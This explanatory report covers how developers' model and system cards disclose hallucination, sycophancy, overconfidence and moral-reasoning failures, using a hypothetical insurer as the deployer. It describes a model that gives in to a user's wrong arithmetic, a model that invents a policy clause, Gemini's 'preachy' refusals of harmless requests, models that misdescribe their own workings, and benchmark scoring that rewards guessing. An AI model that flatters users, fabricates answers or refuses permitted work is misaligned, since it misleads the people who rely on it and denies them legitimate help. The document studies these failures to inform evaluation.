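# How system cards and model cards disclose limits in reasoning and value judgment

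## What model cards and system cards are, and the four failures at issue

A model card is a usually short document in which the developer of an AI model states the model's purpose, test results and known limits. A system card is longer, often hundreds of pages, and covers both the model and its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish such documents when they release a major model, or soon afterwards.

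Much of the practical interest in these documents comes from *deployers*, organisations that did not train the model but want to use it in a product or an office. A deployer cannot see the training data, may have nobody on staff who can design a good test, and may find that the developer's account of the model's weak points is the fullest it can get. A *limitation disclosure* is any published statement, in words or figures, of how a model fails. It is *decision-useful* if it could change whether, where or with what checks a deployer uses the model.

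The four failures at issue are hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), sycophancy (deferring to the user against the evidence), overconfidence, and poor moral reasoning. All four can occur when nobody is attacking or misusing the model, so they matter even to a deployer whose users are honest.

### The 2019 proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which the mostly Google-based team presented at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. They argued that people who wanted to use a trained model could not know where it would go wrong until it did. They cited Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned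 women. Machine learning had no equivalent of the datasheets that makers of electronic components supply, which describe how a part behaves under different test conditions.

The remedy was a record of one or two pages with nine sections. *Model details* identify the developer, date and version. *Intended use* covers the purposes the developer had in mind and those it rules out, an idea taken partly from warning labels on food and toys. *Factors* are the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and surroundings (such as poor light) across which performance may vary. The next four sections are *metrics*, *evaluation data*, *training data* and *quantitative analyses*, which are the test results. Developers should break these results down by the chosen factors, since a single average can hide a group for whom the model works badly. The last two sections are *ethical considerations* and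 *caveats and recommendations*.

Under "factors", developers should list both the factors they think are relevant and the ones they tested, and explain any difference. The paper's sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists skin type as relevant but untested because the public photo collection used for the test had no labels for it.

The smile card also shows how error rates can inform advice about a model's use. The detector too often labelled older men as smiling when they were not, and it missed many real smiles among men in general. Mitchell and colleagues therefore concluded that it would be most useful where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence, as in an app that picks out "fun moments" from an album. In their other sample card, for a program that scores online comments for toxicity, they ruled out fully automated moderation. They also compared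 a later version of the program with an early one that had performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and concluded that a developer should update the card with every release.

The paper lists several kinds of intended reader, including policymakers, people affected by a model's outputs, and organisations deciding whether to adopt the technology. Deployers belong to the last group.

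### From model cards to system cards

The 2019 template fits general-purpose language models awkwardly. A smile detector has one task and can go wrong in two ways, by missing a smile or by reporting one that is not there. A general-purpose model drafts contracts, explains medical letters and writes software. Its developer cannot list the intended uses in advance, let alone the factors that matter for each, and no single error rate can summarize its performance.

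Customers also rarely use a model on its own. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI's models and found that "the model" and "the deployed system" had become hard to separate. OpenAI described GPT-3 and GPT-4 in research-style reports, but presented GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that decides which of them handles a request. The error rate of either model alone would not be the error rate of the product. Anthropic's current products raise the same problem. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A document about the model alone would not show how the two products differ.

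Political pressure also shaped the contents. Fortune (2025) reported that, at a White House meeting in July 2023, leading AI companies pledged to publish a report on each major release that went beyond the state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, and "significant limitations in performance". The pledge was voluntary, and legal duties to publish came later. The pledge helps explain why system cards contain so much about weapons and hacking, which Mitchell and colleagues did not have in mind.

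People use the two names loosely. Fortune treats them as synonyms. In February 2026 Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, but a few days later, in the same list of corrections, it referred to the "Opus 4.5 model card". The difference that matters to a reader is scope and length, and two documents from September 2026 show how large it can be.

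Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is a model card of about 8,000 characters, or a few printed pages. It lists the inputs the model accepts, Google's distribution channels for it and its intended uses. It also includes a short paragraph on known limitations that briefly mentions hallucinations, and a summary of safety tests. For ten subjects, including training data, acceptable usage and known limitations, it refers the reader to the card for the preceding model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. It gives the results of automated safety tests as differences from that model, so someone with only the new card can see whether a score rose or fell but not the starting score.

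OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, is about thirty times as long. Its chapters cover training, the precautions OpenAI took while using the model internally, harmful requests, resistance to manipulation by users, and alignment, meaning how closely the model follows what its developer and users intend. OpenAI later added appendices on two sibling models and on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. The tests in the card use different setups. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on the model without the surrounding safeguards, but tested behaviour towards users under 18 with the relevant protections in place. Both choices are reasonable, but a deployer has to check which setup produced a figure before applying it to its own product.

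A document's length is not a reliable measure of how much a developer has disclosed. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents as they appear, compared Google's brief overview of Gemini 3 Pro with Anthropic's 150 pages on Opus 4.5. He clearly preferred the longer one but complained that both mentioned tests whose results the companies withheld. A company may also use more than one format. Google publishes short cards but also longer reports, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has chapters on safeguards, monitoring after launch and testing by outsiders.

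A long document also takes some effort to navigate. In the card for Fable and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, dangerous capabilities are in section 2 and cybersecurity is in section 3. Honesty, which a deployer worried about false answers would probably look for first, is in section 6.5.5.

### Who writes the documents, and when

The developer writes the card and usually publishes it with the model, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. But in spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a "preview", without a card, which Fortune described as reneging on the White House pledge. When a card did appear, Kevin Bankston, a specialist in AI governance, told Fortune that the late card and its missing results suggested Google had not finished its safety testing before the release. He said Google might instead have decided to hold results back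 until the model reached all its users, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

Developers sometimes correct their cards after publication. Two days after issuing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed several figures that carried the wrong model's name. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health questions nineteen days after publication, having found that it had misconfigured the test. Dated change logs show these corrections, and a deployer that saved a copy on the first day would do well to check for later changes.

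Developers also run most of the tests. Google's short card relies on the company's own automated tests and on manual attempts to provoke bad behaviour by specialists who were not on the team that built the model. OpenAI's card relies mostly on in-house work, with some outside contributions. The security company Gray Swan, for example, helped test whether instructions hidden in a web page or a file could hijack the model. For the newest Anthropic models, Mowshowitz lists a report on capabilities by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

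A company has an obvious conflict of interest when it sells a product and also chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard format could prevent misleading presentation in the near term. They wanted outside audits alongside the cards. Still, the developer has information that auditors lack by default, such as records of training and of real users' conversations, and some failures may be visible only there.

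### The four failures

*Hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a user uploads a home insurance policy and asks which clause covers burst pipes, and the model replies that clause 14.3 does, up to £5,000, when the policy has only twelve clauses. The definition includes unsupported statements because a model may say something that happens to be true but has no basis in the document, and a user who relies on it is right only by luck. The model could instead reply that it does not know or that the document does not settle the question, which is called *abstention*.

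*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, praising or giving way to a user against the evidence. For example, a user asks for 15 percent of 240 and the model correctly answers 36. The user replies, "I'm fairly sure it's 32," and the model apologises and confirms that the answer is 32. The user gave no evidence, only a belief. Giving way to a good argument is not sycophancy, and a model that never changed its answer would have a different fault.

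*Overconfidence* is confidence higher than the model's accuracy warrants. For example, a model is overconfident if it answers a hundred questions like which of two small villages lies higher above sea level, states 99 percent confidence each time, and gets only sixty right. A single wrong answer wouldn't show this, because even a model whose 99 percent confidence is justified gets about one answer in a hundred wrong. Overconfidence is therefore assessed over many answers by measuring *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*, a share *p* of the answers it gives at that level is correct. It is overconfident at that level if the share is smaller.

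A *moral-reasoning failure* is a moral verdict or argument that is inconsistent, ignores relevant considerations or shifts with irrelevant wording. For example, a user's father is recovering from surgery and his dog has died, and she asks a model whether to tell him today or wait until he is home. The model advises telling him today because he has a right to know. When she asks again in a new conversation, giving the same facts but listing "wait until he is home" first, the model advises waiting because his recovery comes first. Either answer might be defensible, but the order of the options is not a reason to prefer one.

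These categories overlap. The reply that 15 percent of 240 is 32 is both a false statement and a capitulation, and if the model adds "definitely", the reply may also show overconfidence. The label a developer uses depends largely on how it set up the test.

Some of these failures are much easier to check for than others. For hallucination, there is often a known answer. The policy has twelve clauses, so any two people who read it will agree that a reply citing a fourteenth is wrong. A developer can therefore ask the model thousands of questions with known answers and count the errors. This works less well for long replies, which may contain dozens of statements, including some that can't be verified in any reference work.

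The case of the father and the dog has no answer key. Thoughtful people disagree about it, and would even if they had all the facts. A tester can still check narrower things, such as whether the verdict stays the same when the question is reworded and whether the reply considers what the father himself would want. But a model that passes these checks may be giving the same bad advice every time. A tester can also compare the model's verdicts with those of a panel of people, but that only measures agreement with the panel. An answer key works well enough for moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, but people seldom need advice on those.

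Evaluators can check for sycophancy when a user disputes a piece of arithmetic, but much less easily when the user wants an opinion of a poem. Measuring overconfidence requires many questions with known answers.

### An insurer as deployer

Take an insurer that sells home and travel policies and wants a model to answer customers' questions on its website. It would buy access from a developer, supply its policy documents and write some instructions. If the model gets an answer wrong, a customer may count on cover she does not have, or never make a claim to which she was entitled. No developer can test its model on this insurer's policies and customers, so no card will answer all of the insurer's questions. A good one would reduce the number that the insurer has to investigate for itself. Before signing, it would need to know:

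- How often a reply about a policy contains a false statement when the model has the text of the policy to hand. An error rate on trivia questions answered from memory is a poor substitute.
- What the model does when the documents do not settle the matter. Guessing is dangerous, but a model that abstains on half of the easy questions saves the call centre very little work.
- Whether a correct answer survives an insistent customer. Someone with water coming through the ceiling has every reason to argue that the policy covers it.
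- Whether the model's confidence tracks its accuracy closely enough to act as a switch, so that staff take over whenever it falls below, say, 90 percent.
- How the model handles questions with a moral side. A customer may ask whether she ought to mention an earlier leak that the claim form does not ask about, and two customers who put that question in different words should not get opposite advice.
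- Whether the developer ran its tests on the version, settings and safeguards that the insurer would actually be buying, and in the languages its customers write in.

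## Warnings stated in words, without measurements

The most minimal disclosures name a known failure without measuring it. For example, a developer writes that the model may hallucinate but gives no rate, so the deployer has to find out how often it happens and on which questions. Google's model cards put such statements under the heading "Known Limitations". Google has kept much the same template since 2025, so readers can compare the wording across models.

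### The reasoning limits that Google stopped naming

Fortune reported that Google had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publicly disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore put both this promise and the White House pledge in doubt. A spokesperson told Fortune on April 2, 2025 that a card was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later. The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16.

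In a revised version dated May 9, Google warned that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models" (large general-purpose models), such as hallucinations. It also named weaknesses in causal understanding, complex logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened if something had been different).

Insurers deal with such questions every day, for example whether a pipe would have burst if the owner had left the heating on, or whether a garden wall fell because of a storm or because it had been leaning for years. Google gave no error rate for any of the three weaknesses, but an insurer that read the card at least knew what to test. The separate field on safety limitations was also fairly concrete. Google admitted that the model sometimes refused harmless requests and that its refusals could sound "preachy".

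By November 2025, the limitations field no longer listed the three reasoning weaknesses. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), it covers hallucinations, "occasional slowness or timeout issues" and the model's knowledge cutoff date. Google introduced this card as containing more essential information than earlier ones, though this is true of other fields, such as the one on training data.

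Google did not explain the cut. It may have removed the text because Gemini 3 Pro reasons better, or only to shorten the paragraph. The Gemini 3 Pro card does report that the model significantly outperformed 2.5 Pro on tests that demand reasoning. But none of the benchmarks in the results table for 2.5 Pro was aimed at causal or counterfactual reasoning, so readers can't tell from the cards how large those weaknesses were or whether they shrank.

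### Following the references from card to card

Many of Google's later cards send the reader elsewhere for limitations. The limitations entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) only refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card, and the entry in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) only refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card. The sentence about hallucinations returned two months later in *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), and Google kept it in *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and in the card for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of these three also refers to the card before it.

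| Model | Date of card | What the "Known Limitations" entry covers | Card it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 | Hallucinations, causal understanding, complex logical deduction, counterfactual reasoning, knowledge cutoff | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Hallucinations, slowness and timeouts, knowledge cutoff | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Nothing | Gemini 3 Pro |
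| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Nothing | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Hallucinations, jailbreaks, slowness and timeouts, knowledge cutoff | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | As for 3.6 Flash, with an older cutoff for some domains | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | As for 3.7 Flash, plus heavier use of tokens | Gemini 3.7 Flash |

A reader who starts with the Gemini 3.8 Flash card and follows every reference opens six cards, ending with the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The first and last cards contain the same sentence about hallucinations, except for the model name.

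Google's additions over time mostly concern speed, cost and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its safety rules. The entry describes the remedy for jailbreaks more than the problem. Google wrote in July that it had "recently strengthened" its protections, and used the same words in August and September. The information about knowledge cutoffs is more useful. Google gave a cutoff of March 2026 for 3.6 Flash. For the next two models, Google DeepMind added that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. It did not name the domains, but an insurer can supply current rules with every question instead of relying on the model's memory.

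The Gemini 3 Pro card contains one warning directly relevant to the insurer's list, though under a different heading. Google DeepMind included among the model's main risks "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations", meaning that replies may get worse as a conversation goes on. A customer with water coming through the ceiling will probably ask more than one question. Google did not repeat the warning in the 3.8 Flash card, so the insurer cannot tell whether it still applies.

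Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) covers a model that helps robots interpret their surroundings. Google built the model on Gemini 3.5 Flash and trained it on additional data about physical tasks. For limitations, the card also refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card, which points to the 3 Flash card, which points to the 3 Pro card. A robotics company that follows these references learns that the model may hallucinate or time out, but finds nothing about misjudged distances or dropped objects. Google DeepMind's earlier card, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (April 2026), likewise refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card.

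References of this kind are harmless for hardware or architecture, which often stay the same from one model to the next, but behaviour is more likely to change. In 2025 Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report only "once per model family". Bankston, the governance specialist who had criticised the late card, worried that Google might stop releasing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which a developer has trained further for a particular purpose. He pointed out that such versions can behave very differently from the original model. Google trained the robotics model, for example, for work that Gemini 3 Pro was not built to do.

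### More specific warnings in Google's other documents

Google Cloud's documentation on Gemini and responsible AI mentions overconfidence, which does not appear in the limitations entry of any card in the table. Google Cloud warns that a model may be overconfident in "edge cases", unusual situations that the training data represents poorly, and may also misread the context there.

Google Cloud doesn't give an error rate either, but it does say when errors are more likely. The insurer can infer that a confident answer about a burst pipe deserves more trust than an equally confident one about a stolen beehive, and it can test more questions about beehives. Because the warning covers Gemini products in general, it doesn't help anyone choose between two versions of the model.

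Google also gives ordinary users more detailed warnings than the cards do. On its help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, Google explains that Gemini can present inaccurate information as fact. For example, the model may wrongly describe how it works, including how Google trained it and how it cites sources. If a customer complains about a wrong answer, an insurer using the model should therefore not file the model's own account of how it reached that answer as an explanation.

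The robotics card has the firmest wording of any of these documents. Under "Acceptable Usage", Google DeepMind requires users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport, where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone or damage property. The card gives no measurement with this restriction, but a hospital doesn't need one to know that it may not rely on the model to guide a robot around patients.

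### Google's reply about hallucination rates

In May 2026, the month Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, Mashable asked the company about the lack of hallucination data in its cards and argued that Google was depriving users of information that would help them judge the model's answers.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company takes "a rigorous approach" to defining and measuring attributes such as helpfulness, tone and sycophancy. The spokesperson called balancing creativity and factual correctness a challenge for the whole industry and said that "hallucination rates have steadily fallen as core model capabilities advance", but Google did not supply the rates.

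Judging by the reply, Google probably has figures it could publish, because it could not know that rates have fallen steadily without measuring several models in a comparable way. The remark about sycophancy is also odd, because the word does not appear in any of the cards' seven limitations entries. Google apparently measures both failures, but the entries name only one and give no figure for either.

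Outsiders do publish hallucination scores, and some favour Google. In early November, Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that benchmarks had found Carbon the least likely of the leading models to hallucinate. Late that month, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, listed a card for a sibling model, Gemini 4 Argon, but none for Carbon. Unless Google regards the Argon card as covering both, a deployer considering Carbon could read favourable news coverage but had no limitations field to consult.

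### Whether words can be enough

A card can reasonably leave rates out. A hallucination rate depends on the questions asked as much as on the model, so deployers would be tempted to apply a single figure where it does not hold.

Figures are also easy to misread. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash scored 91 percent on an outside measure of hallucination. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that the model made up an answer 91 percent of the time when it should have admitted that it did not know, not that 91 percent of all its answers were false. A carefully worded warning might mislead fewer people than that number did.

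But Google often publishes figures that depend on the conditions of use. The Gemini 2.5 Pro card has half a page on how its scores were obtained, including how many attempts each model had and whether it could reason before answering. The results table for Gemini 3.5 Flash even gives separate scores for one test at two input lengths. The test measures how well a model handles long inputs, here by having it pick out the right one of eight similar passages. Google DeepMind reported a score of 77.3 percent on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) and 26.6 percent at a million tokens, the longest input the model accepts.

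An insurer that had planned to load its entire archive of policies into every query would change its plans after reading those two numbers. They are probably the card's most useful statement of a limit for making decisions, but they are in the results table, and the limitations entry refers the reader to another document. The score at a million tokens rose to 54.0 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, which also accepts a million tokens, Google DeepMind reported a score only at the shorter length, 97.0 percent. Neither card's limitations entry mentions long inputs.

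So the difficulty of stating a rate fairly does not explain why the field has none. It also does not excuse the wording, which is weak even as a verbal warning. The statement that a model "may exhibit" some general limitations would be true whether the model hallucinated almost never or almost always, and no test result could show it to be false. It is equally true of every competing product, so it cannot help anyone choose among them. It might still help a first-time buyer who has never heard of hallucination, and Google can point to it when a customer complains.

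A missing rate is therefore the smaller part of the problem. The beehive warning and the ban on safety-critical robotics have no rates either, but both could change what a deployer does, because one describes a condition in which the model fails and the other rules out a use. Google's 2025 list of reasoning weaknesses was only partly useful. It named kinds of questions a tester could work with, but it gave no examples and didn't indicate how serious the problem was.

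Even well-worded warnings also do not show small changes between releases. The May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a single limitations entry for two releases of the model, but its results table lists a separate score for each on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The March release answered 52.9 percent correctly and the May release 50.8 percent. The gap is small enough to be noise, and the card does not show how many of the remaining answers were false and how many were abstentions. Still, a deployer about to switch to the newer release could see that it had not become more accurate on such questions. The results tables for Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash have no row for factuality.

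## Tests with known answers: false statements and overconfidence

A SimpleQA score like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts only correct answers. Two models that answer the same number of questions correctly get the same score, even if one replies "I don't know" to the rest and the other makes up answers. The first would suit an insurer much better, but a tester can only distinguish them by counting abstentions separately from errors.

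### How a closed-book test works

A closed-book test measures what a model can answer from memory. The tester asks the model questions with short, undisputed answers, such as the year in which Britain's Marine Insurance Act became law (1906), without giving it web search or reference documents. A grader, usually another language model, compares each reply with the correct answer. The grader marks "1906" as correct, "1909" as incorrect, and "I don't know" as an abstention. Some testers also have a grade for partial answers.

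The tester then has to turn the counts into a score. Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions (accuracy) | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 30% | 10% |
| Right minus wrong (net score) | 60 − 30 = 30 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
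| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 30 / 40 = 75% | 10 / 50 = 20% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 30 / 90 = 33% | 10 / 60 = 17% |

The figures measure different things. The share wrong out of all questions shows how many false answers someone would read after asking all 100, which is 30 from model A and 10 from model B. The net score subtracts false answers from correct ones. The 75 and 20 percent show how often each model made something up when it failed to give the right answer. A customer would probably care most about the last row, the chance that an answer she has just received is wrong.

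The 75 and 20 percent figures are the easiest to misread. A model that attempted every question and got 95 right and 5 wrong would score 100 percent on that measure, the worst possible result. A model that got 10 wrong and abstained on the other 90 would score 10 percent, a much better result, despite getting nothing right.

Whether A or B is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a false one loses *k* points, A scores 60 − 30*k* and B scores 50 − 10*k*, so they tie when *k* is 0.5. A deployer should prefer B if a false answer does more than half as much harm as a correct one does good. For an insurer whose website promises cover that doesn't exist, *k* is well above 0.5, while for an app that suggests names for pets, it may not be. Any deployer can do this calculation with its own value of *k* if the developer publishes all three counts.

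### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced an independent closed-book test that counts abstentions. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. The test's 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains, including business, law and health. The main result is a net score from −100 to 100.

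The results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also gives a "hallucination rate", which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and missing answers. The 75 and 20 percent scores for models A and B are hallucination rates.

Gemini 3 Flash's 91 percent, which TechRadar had to explain, was a rate of this kind. Artificial Analysis put the same model's accuracy at 54 percent, so it failed to answer 46 of every 100 questions correctly. It gave false answers to 91 percent of those 46, or about 42 of the original 100.

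Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79 percent of the questions correctly at the same setting. By the same arithmetic, it answers about 12 percent of the questions falsely. Since it misses 21 percent, its hallucination rate is 12/21, or more than half. It has the best net score because it answers correctly more often than its competitors, but it still usually gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one.

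Gemini 4 Carbon and the related model Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Whatever its accuracy, Carbon can't have given false answers to more than about 4 of every 100 questions. Fable 5.2, run at three different settings, takes the top three places on net score, and the lowest of the three scores is 64. Carbon ranks below that despite making so few errors, so it must have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly and abstained or answered only in part on most of the rest. An insurer most concerned about false answers might start with Carbon, while a firm whose staff check every reply might find Fable more useful.

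A low hallucination rate is not evidence that a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8 percent, but its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small is unlikely to know much law or medicine, so it probably ranks well because it abstains.

A year ago the positions of Anthropic and Google were reversed. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. Anthropic led because its models had low hallucination rates, while xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A month later Google released Gemini 3 Flash, which had a hallucination rate of 91 percent. In a later ranking by Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57 percent, and a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17 percent.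 A developer's reputation for accuracy or caution can evidently become outdated within a few releases.

Comparing results across these dates requires some caution because version 1.1 dropped "saturated" questions, which nearly all strong models answer correctly. This lowered most net scores even though the models had not changed. The hallucination rate should have moved less, since it depends only on questions that a model does not answer correctly.

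Developers could also train their models, deliberately or not, on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. The company keeps other questions private, and in October 2026 it compared 86 models' scores on the two sets. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, and the ranking was almost the same. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation, and it makes developers' own results on the public questions somewhat more credible.

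### Anthropic's results

For its September 1, 2026, card on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic itself ran the public part of AA-Omniscience on Mythos 5.1. It reported a net score of 0.57, which is 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. The score was slightly below that of the preceding model, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above those of all other Claude models.

The two models had similar net scores, but Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The net score stays about the same if those two increases are about equal. For a deployer who thinks a false answer does more harm than a correct one does good (*k* above 1), Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse on this test.

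Anthropic disclosed this change well. It appears in the executive summary as well as on page 123, and a chart divides each model's replies into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. An insurer that had designed its website around Mythos 5's tendency to abstain would know to retest the site before switching models.

Anthropic ran all the tests in its chapter on honesty on Mythos, but most customers can buy only Fable 5.1. When Fable's safeguards block a request about biology or hacking, it may pass the request to an older Claude model, whose factual accuracy may differ. This makes no difference for most questions about burst pipes, but a laboratory supplier would have reason to ask about it. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Fable 5.2 "Default Fallback", so they appear to include such handovers.

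Misreporting a document is a different fault from guessing from memory. In simulated conversations elsewhere in the same card, Mythos 5.1 invented or misrepresented the contents of files and earlier messages significantly less often than previous Claude models. An insurer that supplies its policies with every question should probably give this finding more weight than the closed-book result.

### Why scoring can reward guessing

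Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual way of scoring tests encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model is 10 percent sure of somebody's birthday, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy. It would still be better if the model were only 1 percent sure. Students guess for the same reason in exams that don't deduct marks for wrong answers. Developers want high scores and adjust their training accordingly, so their models learn to guess when they are unsure, even outside tests.

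Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nearly all of them gave no credit for abstaining. In a post about the paper, OpenAI illustrated the effect of this scoring with SimpleQA results for two of its models. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent of the questions correctly, got 75 percent wrong and abstained on 1 percent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly, got 26 percent wrong and abstained on 52 percent. On a leaderboard that showed only accuracy, o4-mini would be two points ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

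The paper also attributes some errors to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there only once, then, under the paper's assumptions, a model trained purely to predict text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Better scoring would not supply the missing birthdays, but it would make "I don't know" a more worthwhile answer.

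As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in the question. The tester picks a threshold *t* and tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This comes to zero exactly when *p* equals *t*, so answering pays above the threshold and abstaining pays below it. With a threshold of 50 percent the penalty is one point, and the total is the familiar net score. With a threshold of 90 percent the penalty is nine points. Model A's replies would then earn 60 − 270 = −210 points and model B's 50 − 90 = −40, so a model that never answered anything would beat both. That comparison is a little unfair, since neither model knew about the penalty, and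 a good one would have abstained more often if it had.

The argument shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not how much of today's guessing it causes. Developers also have commercial reasons to want a model that nearly always answers. The two OpenAI models do show that a developer can greatly change the abstention rate with little loss of accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues thought that a few specialised hallucination tests would achieve little as long as the prominent leaderboards kept rewarding guesses. At least one of those leaderboards now penalises guessing. According to *aa intelligence index*, an explainer on Sebastian Raschka's website, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall index gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10 percent and the non-hallucination rate (100 percent minus the hallucination rate) 5 percent. Model A would score 7.25 points (6 for accuracy and 1.25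 for not hallucinating), and Model B would score 9 (5 and 4). A would score higher on accuracy alone, so a developer that cares about this index has some reason to build B, though 85 percent of the index comes from other tests.

### Calibration

A threshold is useful only if the model is reasonably well calibrated. An overconfident model will answer many questions it should decline, and the insurer will switch to human staff too late to catch the errors.

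Testers have three common ways to measure how confident a model is. They can read the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, if the developer gives access to it. They can ask the model to state a percentage. Or they can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. These methods can give different results for the same model, so a claim about calibration should include the method used.

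The usual summary figure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, and the vertical bars mean that the sign of the gap is ignored. Suppose a model answers 100 questions as follows.

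| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points | 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points | 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.095, so the model's confidence is off by 9.5 percentage points on average. This figure combines overconfidence in the first group with underconfidence in the last. It doesn't show how many wrong answers would reach customers, which matters most to the insurer. With a threshold of 90 percent, all 50 answers in the first group would go straight to customers, and ten of them would be wrong.

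A model can also have a low ECE and still give confidence figures that are useless. This model gets 73 of the 100 questions right. If it had claimed 73 percent confidence every time, its ECE would be zero, but the insurer could not have used those figures to separate good answers from bad. A calibration plot, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, shows where the two differ and whether the model's confidence varies at all between answers it gets right and answers it gets wrong. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it.

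OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 includes two such plots. Both use the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options A to D on a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The plot for the model after its initial training on text follows the diagonal closely, with an ECE of 0.007. After the further training that made the model a usable assistant, the ECE was 0.074, about ten times as high. OpenAI wrote that this further training "hurts calibration significantly".

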